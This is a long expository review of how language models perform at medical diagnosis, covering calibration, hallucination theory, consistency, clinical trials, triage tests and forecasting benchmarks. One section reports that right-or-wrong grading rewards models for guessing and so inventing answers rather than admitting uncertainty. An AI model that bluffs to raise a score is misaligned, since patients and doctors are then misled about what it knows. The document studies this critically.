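The percentages alone can't establish what Shin and colleagues call a calibration deficit. A perfectly calibrated model that is 95% confident in 1,000 answers and 50% confident in 20 would make about 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, so five-sixths of its errors would be in high-confidence answers. The percentages do show that a patient or doctor who double-checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed most of the dangerous ones.

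Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, and larger models and longer reasoning generally helped. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right. Even a model that is often right can do worse than this baseline if it is overconfident. With four options per question, a random guesser that always states 25% confidence has a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better), while a model that is right 75% of the time but always states 100% scores 0.25.

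Models seem to be most overconfident on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry and asked how likely it was to resolve each one. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Resolving any of them is impressive, but its estimates had a Brier score of 0.351 (lower is better), and stating 10.3% every time would have scored 0.09. The medical equivalent would be a patient with an illness nobody has explained, which is when a doctor most needs to know that the problem is beyond the model's ability.

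### Probabilities before and after a test

Exam questions measure confidence in an answer. Doctors also need the probability of each disease, and need it to change by the right amount when a result arrives. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians who had taken part in an earlier survey. The survey described five simple cases for which research gives a correct range, and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Because GPT-4's answers vary, the researchers ran every case 100 times. These are the median estimates after a positive result:

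| Case | Correct probability | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Suspected urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Hypothetical disease and test | 2% | 95% | 2% |

GPT-4 was far better than the clinicians on breast cancer and on the hypothetical disease, which only required applying Bayes' rule. It was about as bad as they were on two cases and worse on the urinary infection case, where the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms of infection. Some clinicians noticed this, while GPT-4 apparently accepted the suspected infection without question.

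After a negative result, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians in all five cases, and it also did better before testing. This was partly because its answers varied less. Before the urine test, its median estimate of 26% was further from the truth (at most 1%) than the clinicians' median of 20%. But a quarter of the clinicians said 50% or more, which raised their average error to 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for GPT-4.

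The clinicians' own estimates were poor, so beating them doesn't make GPT-4's probabilities good enough to act on. A journal had published the survey in 2021, so the cases may have been in GPT-4's training text. Later tests were harder. When Gao and colleagues gave two open models the measurements of real hospital patients and asked for a percentage, the answers were no better than chance. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in which 21 models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad, uncertain differential while the evidence was incomplete.

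### Why a good predictor invents facts

Overconfidence is most obvious when a model hallucinates, or makes something up. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a good base model has to invent facts sometimes, even if everything in its training text is true. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which follow no pattern. Nobody can work these out the way someone who has learned arithmetic can work out a new sum.

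Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about famous people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. The same reasoning applies to the next birthday statement anyone writes, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. Statisticians call this a Good-Turing estimate.

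A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would never invent one, but it would give zero probability to about 20% of future birthday statements, and its loss on them would be infinite. To predict well, a model has to put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has no information about, spread over 365 possible dates. When software uses these probabilities to write birthday statements, about 20% of the statements will give birthdays the model has no information about, and 364 in 365 of those will be false.

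Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, W is the smallest number of wrong answers a question can have, and N is the number of training examples. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real text. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 possible wrong dates, a billion examples and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least about 19%. With a million examples instead, the minimum drops to about 8%. The minimum can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

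The proof applies to any system whose output matches the distribution of its training text, including one that produced whole documents at once instead of one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also produce one word at a time when they speak. The theorem therefore supports critics who connect invented facts with training on text, but the cause is fitting the distribution of that text, not predicting the next token.

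In medicine, arbitrary facts include the dose used in an obscure trial or the findings in a single case report. The link between heart failure and swollen ankles is different, because it appears in thousands of texts and follows from how the heart works. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason to expect models to invent details that appeared once in the training data, but no reason to expect them to invent facts about common medicine. A doctor can't always tell which kind of fact an answer contains.

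Models also get facts wrong that they could have learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if someone uses a base model's probabilities to sort statements into true and false, the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice the error rate of that sorting. This result applies to errors caused by a weak model as well as those caused by missing information. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, correctly counted one.

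### What the theorem does not cover

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models." A program that answered from a stored list and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything. But it would be badly miscalibrated by the theorem's definition, because it would admit ignorance far more often than people do in real text.

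Calibration has two meanings here. In the theorem, a calibrated model produces statements about as often as they occur in text. A doctor wants a model's stated confidence to match how often its answers are right. A model can do that and still decline to guess a birthday, so developers don't have to choose between this kind of calibration and truth.

A deployed system can also look facts up. Kalai and Vempala point out that titles of books and articles usually appear many times in training text, so statistics alone don't force a model to invent references. They add that consulting a database can reduce the errors that remain. But search won't help with a miscalculation, and the system still has to respond when the search finds nothing useful.

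### How grading teaches guessing

The theorem can't explain why assistants still invent facts, since post-training could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* returns to the birthday example, where a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none.

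Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of the 30 right and scores 76, while giving 24 false answers. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will release the one that invents answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

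They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With a target of 90%, each error loses nine points. The cautious model still scores 70, and the guessing model falls to −140. This is the same calculation as Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, with answering in place of treating. If the benefit of a right answer is 1 and the harm of a wrong one is 9, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 90%.

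Their argument proves that guessing improves scores under the usual grading, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem grading causes. Damani and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some support, since changing the reward made the model's confidence much more accurate.

In a clinic, asking for more information is often better than guessing or declining to answer. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that a framework called BODHI, which prompts models to consider their uncertainty, raised the share of cases in which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and raised another model's share from zero to about 74%. The developers have tested BODHI only on written cases. They still need to show that the questions lead to better decisions, because a model that asked a question every time would also score well on this measure.

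### Getting the right answer every time

In many medical evaluations, the model answers each question only once. In 2025, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues gave five chatbots information from 300 hospital discharge summaries (*Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*). OpenAI's o3 named the main diagnosis correctly for 270 patients, but it ran only once per patient, so the study can't show whether it would get the same 270 right on a second run.

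The most thorough recent test of consistency, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 questions about everyday tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

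The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated runs and the variations in a family of questions, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Given several attempts, all five solved every family at least once, so they had the ability but did not apply it consistently.

Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its failures are random. This matters to a hospital that chains several steps together, because one failure can spoil the result. The hospital's choice of model also matters. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the models tested, which included cheaper, faster models as well as the leading ones.

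Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A doctor who types in a patient's history may therefore see fewer lapses than one who uploads a photograph of a chart, but only a medical version of the test could confirm that.

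In a small medical test of the same kind, Shin and colleagues asked each question about a radiology report with and without the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. Adding those details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by 11%. The effect was barely statistically significant, but the details should not have affected the answers to most of the questions.

### Should the answer always be identical?

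Greedy selection comes close to giving the identical answers Anders wanted. Shin and colleagues used it for all 12,000 answers, and the models still produced the dangerous errors described above. A fixed setting makes an error repeatable, which helps engineers find it, but every patient with the same findings then receives the same bad advice.

Voting has the same limitation. If a model gives one diagnosis in 80% of runs and another in 20%, the majority of 11 runs will be the first diagnosis about 99% of the time. The answer becomes much more consistent, but this helps patients only if the first diagnosis is right. In Rodman and colleagues' urinary infection case, at least half of GPT-4's 100 estimates after the positive test fell between 90% and 95%, although the true probability was at most 8%. The clinicians' estimates varied far more, and some were much closer.

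Human experts don't always give identical answers either. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on British clinical examinations for doctors, which found that differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Medicine manages variable judgment partly through fixed checks, and hospitals can do the same with a model.

One such check, conformal prediction, turns uncertain answers into a list that includes the right answer at a known rate. A hospital would take, say, 1,000 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and find the probability cutoff at which the model's list of diseases includes the right one in 90% of cases. It would then apply that cutoff to new patients. If the new patients resemble the past ones, about 90% of their lists will include the right disease, however badly calibrated the model is. In the Arabic and English tests, the method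 achieved the target rate in every setting. But the lists were informative only when the model was accurate, because a weak model can meet the target only by listing nearly every possible answer.

Ordinary programs can also check some of a model's output without using probability. In Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues' test, o3 got 90% of diagnoses right but only 45.3% of the corresponding billing codes. These codes come from a published list, so a program can check whether a model's code exists and matches the diagnosis. A program can also compare every prescription a model drafts with the patient's allergies and a table of drug interactions. It will raise the same warning each time, even if the model's wording changes, but it can't check whether the diagnosis behind the prescription is right.

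## How models have performed in diagnostic studies

Two studies from April 2026 tested whether language models can produce a good differential diagnosis, using different tasks and very different marking rules, and their results seem to disagree. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model did better than two hospital specialists on real emergency patients. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on written cases and reported failure rates for differential diagnosis that often exceeded 80%.

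### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues picked 76 patients at random from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. For each patient, they took the text in the hospital's records at three points: at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, and two specialists in internal medicine read the text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other specialists graded the lists without knowing which were the model's. They usually said they couldn't tell when asked to guess whether a person or a model had written a list.

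They graded on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A list scores 5 if the exact diagnosis is anywhere on it and 4 if it contains something very close. These are the shares of lists that scored 4 or 5:

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

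At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients, one doctor with 42, and the other with 38. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

The triage figures are also the easiest to interpret. An earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains that the later texts included the treating doctors' own reasoning and, on admission, their assessment and plan. Anyone who simply repeated the diagnosis those doctors favoured would often have scored well. The comparison is still fair, because o1 and the specialists read the same notes, but 81.6% overstates what o1 could work out from the findings alone. (The journal version dropped the word "superhuman" from the title.)

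The specialists couldn't see the patients, as they normally would when making a diagnosis. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the test can't show how often o1 would suggest a serious disease in someone who could safely go home. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs care first and where to send each patient, and a list of diagnoses doesn't answer either question.

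The result counts against the third premise of the argument from training, that word statistics are not enough for expert work. In the wide sense of "word statistics", o1 had little else to go on, and it still ranked diseases better than specialists who read the same text. The result also supports the reply's premise that medical text contains the regularities that link findings to diseases. It can't show that next-token prediction alone was responsible for o1's performance, because OpenAI also trained o1 with reinforcement learning.

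### The same model on written cases

Most of Brodeur and colleagues' other experiments used o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. On 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. In a subset of 70 cases, it named the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain much of o1-preview's performance, since its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

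One of these cases shows how generous the Bond scale is. The patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. The model o1-preview listed anthrax first, tularaemia second and the correct infection third, and received the full 5 points. This scoring is reasonable for a list meant to remind a doctor of possibilities, but not for a system that acts on its first answer.

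The model's advantage also varied with the task. On five cases about treatment and other next steps, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, while doctors in an earlier study had scored 34% with their usual resources and 41% with GPT-4. On 18 teaching cases, graders measured the share of diseases too dangerous to miss that appeared on each list of possible diagnoses at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or the doctors. A clear advantage in finding the correct diagnosis therefore may not extend to listing the dangerous alternatives.

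### What counted as a failure

Rao and colleagues used 29 cases from the MSD Manual, each of which proceeds from a differential diagnosis to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. The questions were select-all-that-apply, but the models answered in free text, and a medical student matched each answer to the options. An answer earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Any other answer counted as a "failure", including a list with four of five correct diagnoses or one with all five plus an incorrect one.

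Under such a rule, a model with fairly good judgement can have a very high failure rate. If a model is right about each of ten options 85% of the time, independently, it will get all ten right only 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it will fail 80% of the time. A question about the final diagnosis involves fewer diseases, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Other figures in the paper suggest that many of the failed lists were partly right. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and in a statistical model of the results, accuracy was only about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. Those numbers would be hard to reconcile with failure rates above 80% unless the accuracy measure gave credit for partly correct answers.

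No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how often they would have failed under the same rule. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the study to compare models with clinicians, but their discussion contrasts doctors who keep several possibilities open with models that "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The models' failure rate can't establish that they do this, because a list failed whether it was too short or too long.

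Differences in scoring and task therefore explain most of the conflict. Brodeur and colleagues counted a list as correct if any entry was right, and extra entries did not lower the score. Rao and colleagues would have failed the list that began with anthrax unless its diseases exactly matched the answer key. The models did best on Rao and colleagues' final-diagnosis questions, which were the part of that test closest to finding the true diagnosis.

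The scoring doesn't fully explain the weaker results on differentials, because the models were less accurate on them even by the more lenient measure. The newest of the 21 models, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, date from the second half of 2025. The models might have done better with their usual settings, since the researchers left optional reasoning modes and web search switched off. The study also can't test the reply's first premise, that a differential ranks diseases by probability, because the answer key contains no probabilities. It tests whether a model's list of diseases worth considering matches the manual's.

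### Recognising an answer or working it out

If models pass medical exams mainly by recognising familiar answers, that supports the second premise of the argument from training in its narrow sense. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions.

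All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, from the same month, fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no comparable training in reasoning, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three, including GPT-4o, fell by 26 to 37 percentage points.

The altered questions are harder than the originals, so Bedi and colleagues set too strict a standard when they argue that a model that truly reasoned through the questions would have scored the same on both versions. When the correct option is present, a model only has to judge that it is better than the others, but when it is removed, the model has to decide that the best remaining option isn't good enough. Exam writers also rarely make "none of the other answers" correct, so a test-taker who knows this will hesitate to choose it. Doctors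 might also score lower on the altered questions, but the study didn't test any.

Llama lost nearly half of its correct answers when one familiar phrase was removed, which suggests that it had often relied on recognising the phrase. DeepSeek R1 kept about nine-tenths of its correct answers, so recognition can't explain most of its score. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that training a model to reason reduces the effects of next-token prediction but doesn't remove them. The clinical equivalent of the altered question is a patient who has none of the diseases the doctor has suggested.

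### When the model has to ask

In the tests described so far, someone else had already collected the findings. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, were among the first to test models without that help. They used the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder or colon. Privacy rules barred them from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they tested models based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

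Even when given all the information, the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points below doctors on a sample of 80 patients. When the models had to request examinations, blood tests and scans themselves, their average accuracy on the full set of patients fell by 11 to 13 points. The standard chat version of Llama 2, for example, fell from 58.8% to 45.5%, and it often gave a diagnosis before it had the necessary tests.

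The models also failed to use information they had already been given. The researchers gave them blood results along with the normal range and asked whether each result was low, normal or high. Llama 2's chat version recognised only 26.5% of the low results. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" changed one model's accuracy on one disease by more than ten points. These failures supported the objection well at the time, but results from models this old are weak evidence about current ones.

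Models' difficulty with questioning patients seems to have lasted longer. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on 468 simulated patients. Diagnostic accuracy was 12.75% lower when the models had to question the patient than when they received the whole case at once. The errors came mostly from settling on a diagnosis too early and asking questions that yielded little information. The orchestrators for choosing tests try to correct this weakness. The reply's first premise doesn't account for it, because that premise covers only ranking.

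Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), first announced in January 2024, is a language model system trained for medical conversation. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor had two text conversations, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors then judged the conversations and diagnoses.

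AMIE's differential diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis or the whole list. Comparing only the first diagnosis is fairer, because AMIE always gave ten possibilities while the doctors gave about five on average. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality. The doctors were at a disadvantage because few of them were used to consulting by text chat.

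To find out where AMIE's advantage came from, the researchers had it make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. It was about as accurate with those as with its own conversations, and more accurate than the doctors in both cases. So AMIE and the doctors had obtained about equally useful information, and AMIE had interpreted it better. This directly supports the reply, since AMIE's strength was estimating what is likely given the findings. But the actors had learned a scenario with a known diagnosis, whereas real patients forget things, change their story and mention irrelevant symptoms.

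### Real patients before an appointment

A newer version of AMIE has since talked to real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, invited adults with an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic to chat with it up to five days beforehand. One hundred patients did so between April and November 2025. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text ended in January 2025.

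Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's record. AMIE had listed it for 90% of patients and had put it in the top three for 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's differentials and the doctors'. They rated the treatment plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective, which takes judgement beyond ranking the possible diseases.

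The doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before they saw their patients, so their differentials were not independent of AMIE's. The final diagnosis may not have been independent either. If AMIE suggested sinusitis and the doctor agreed and recorded it without a confirming test, the study would count AMIE as correct. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate this kind of agreement from accuracy.

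A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. That is reassuring, but even if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 100. The clinic had excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had mental health complaints, so the study mostly left out the cases that are hardest to handle by text chat.

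Adam Rodman, who worked on both Boston studies, told Narang that models are good at using information a doctor has selected, or at collecting information from a patient in conversation (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026). He thinks they are bad at the rest of a doctor's job, such as examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice or phoning someone who knows more.

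### When a doctor uses the model

Giving a doctor access to an accurate model doesn't necessarily make the doctor more accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues report a trial from the end of 2023 that randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose up to six written cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with their usual resources alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

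The score covered more than the final diagnosis. Doctors had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each one, choose the most likely and propose up to three next steps. A missing answer scored zero, so a hurried doctor who reached the right diagnosis but left some answers blank would score lower than a model that completed every part. The gap between 92% and 74% may partly reflect how fully the answers were written out.

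It is still surprising that access to GPT-4 helped so little. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt mattered. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while 14 of the 50 doctors had used the chatbot at most once before. Some doctors may also have seen a better answer and kept their own. Either way, GPT-4 could provide useful output that did not reach the doctors' final answers. This doesn't count against any premise about prediction, but it undermines the inference from "the model performs the right operation" to "doctors will diagnose better with it".

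Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with a model's help. On some questions, the model's answer or the sources it cited were wrong, and the invitation to the study didn't mention this. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

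A model can easily raise a doctor's average score while making her worse for some patients. The model was right on 86.4% of the questions the researchers drew from. Suppose a doctor would be right on 70 of 100 questions alone and adopts the model's answer every time. If their errors are unrelated, she corrects about 26 of her own mistakes and gives up about 10 correct answers, so her score rises to 86. The average hides those 10 new errors, which are the danger that the argument from fluency predicts.

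*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from the everyday use of a language model that commented on clinicians' notes at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya from July to September 2024. Physicians who checked the records found that the model had invented facts in 3.4% of them, mostly by misreading abbreviations or drug names. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first version contained a risk that was completely absent from the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged 62% of the time, which means much of the advice, good and bad, had no effect on what they wrote.

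A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then measured whether patients did better when clinicians had a language model. It covered 9,691 patients who visited 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without being physicians, were randomly assigned record software with or without a language model. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it.

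After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the model lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%. The data were compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't show a benefit, though it found no sign of harm. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even a much better diagnostician could have prevented few failures. The trial is one of the few to measure what happens to patients, and it shows that a good differential diagnosis doesn't necessarily lead to a better outcome. It leaves open whether a newer model would do more, or whether the same one would help more in a hospital, where mistakes have larger consequences.

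### When patients use the model

The gap between what a model can do and what its users get from it is even wider for members of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from spring 2024. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

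The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and could therefore see where the information got lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

After consulting a model, fewer than 34.5% of the users named a relevant condition, whichever model they used. The people without a model did significantly better.

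The drop between the two columns comes mostly from what users told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and in nine of those the user never supplied more. Accuracy probably also fell because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users couldn't tell which to keep. The conditions users finally listed were correct 38.7% of the time, barely more often than the models' suggestions.

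Some of the failures were due to the models. Even when given the full scenario, they chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. This is the risk described in the argument from chance, although small differences in wording may also have contributed.

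Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted these problems well. In several comparisons, a model answered over 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right. So a hospital or company that wants to know how well the public will do with a chatbot has to test it with members of the public.

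### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, asked it how urgently patients in 60 written cases needed care. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians had decided the correct level of urgency for each case. In the result that drew the most attention, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, for 52% of emergencies.

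That figure comes from 64 responses to four cases, each describing either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 33 responses that were not urgent enough, 28 were about asthma. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. Pooling both sets would lower the rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the product would fail in real emergencies, which depends on which emergencies its users have.

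The explanations are more informative than the rate. With ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health sometimes named the condition correctly, called it early or mild, and still advised against going straight to hospital. With asthma, it identified the build-up of carbon dioxide in the patient's blood but concluded that this didn't prove the patient's breathing was about to fail. In these responses, it identified the disease but set the threshold for action too high, an error that a correct P(disease | findings) would not have prevented. These cases therefore count against the reply if its supporters think diagnosis is only ranking diseases, but they give little support to the claim that a predictor can't recognise a disease.

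Irrelevant information also changed the product's behaviour. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the advice changed in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative offered reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the product showed a crisis-support banner in all 16 responses when the case included only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, although the danger to the patient was the same.

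*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the 52% came from the test's format. In that test, ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The researchers couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the newest models named in any study in this section.

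In the researchers' own version of the asthma case, the answer format greatly affected some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times when choosing a letter and 25 times when answering freely. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

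The effect reversed with the original cases, though. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses with the original format and 50% with free text. All the free-text failures were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to count as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no same-day option. Many answers also included advice to go to hospital if some further sign was present. A single-message test can't score such advice, because it depends on what the patient says next.

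Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% figure is not a stable property of language models, and their results support this. But the models still had trouble with asthma. With the original wording and format, all eight of the models' failures on the emergency cases involved the asthma patient whose case listed only symptoms and history, which is usually all that someone at home can type in.

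## Law, mathematics, forecasting and other expert fields

Diagnostic studies are hard to score. Some other fields have clearer right answers, so they show more clearly what a system built on prediction can do. They also show how widely the argument from diagnosis applies, because not every expert's job is to say what is likely.

We can compare fields by asking whether the user wants a likely answer or an exact one, whether someone can easily detect an error, and whether the available texts record what happened or only what somebody thought.

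| Task | What the user wants | How an error comes to light | What the texts record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | Likely causes | Slowly, and sometimes never | Mostly doctors' opinions |
| Forecasting | A probability | The event happens or it doesn't | Outcomes as well as opinions |
| Citing a court ruling | An exact reference | A search in a database | The rulings themselves |
| Proving a theorem | A proof without gaps | A proof checker, or weeks of expert reading | Proofs, most of them correct |
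| Calculating a drug dose | An exact number | A second calculation | Published formulas and limits |

A language model's reliability depends on the task rather than the profession. Lawyers, for example, do something close to diagnosis when they estimate a client's chance of winning, but not when they cite a ruling.

### Forecasting

Of these fields, forecasting is the most like medicine. Someone who estimates whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June gives a probability based on the evidence so far, as a doctor does with a patient's findings. News archives also record what the bank then did, so a model can learn from outcomes. A few hundred events can show whether a forecaster is any good, though no single event can show that a forecast of 70% was wrong.

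The main test of forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Its "dataset" questions come from series such as share prices, and its "market" questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast world events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an early result in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026.

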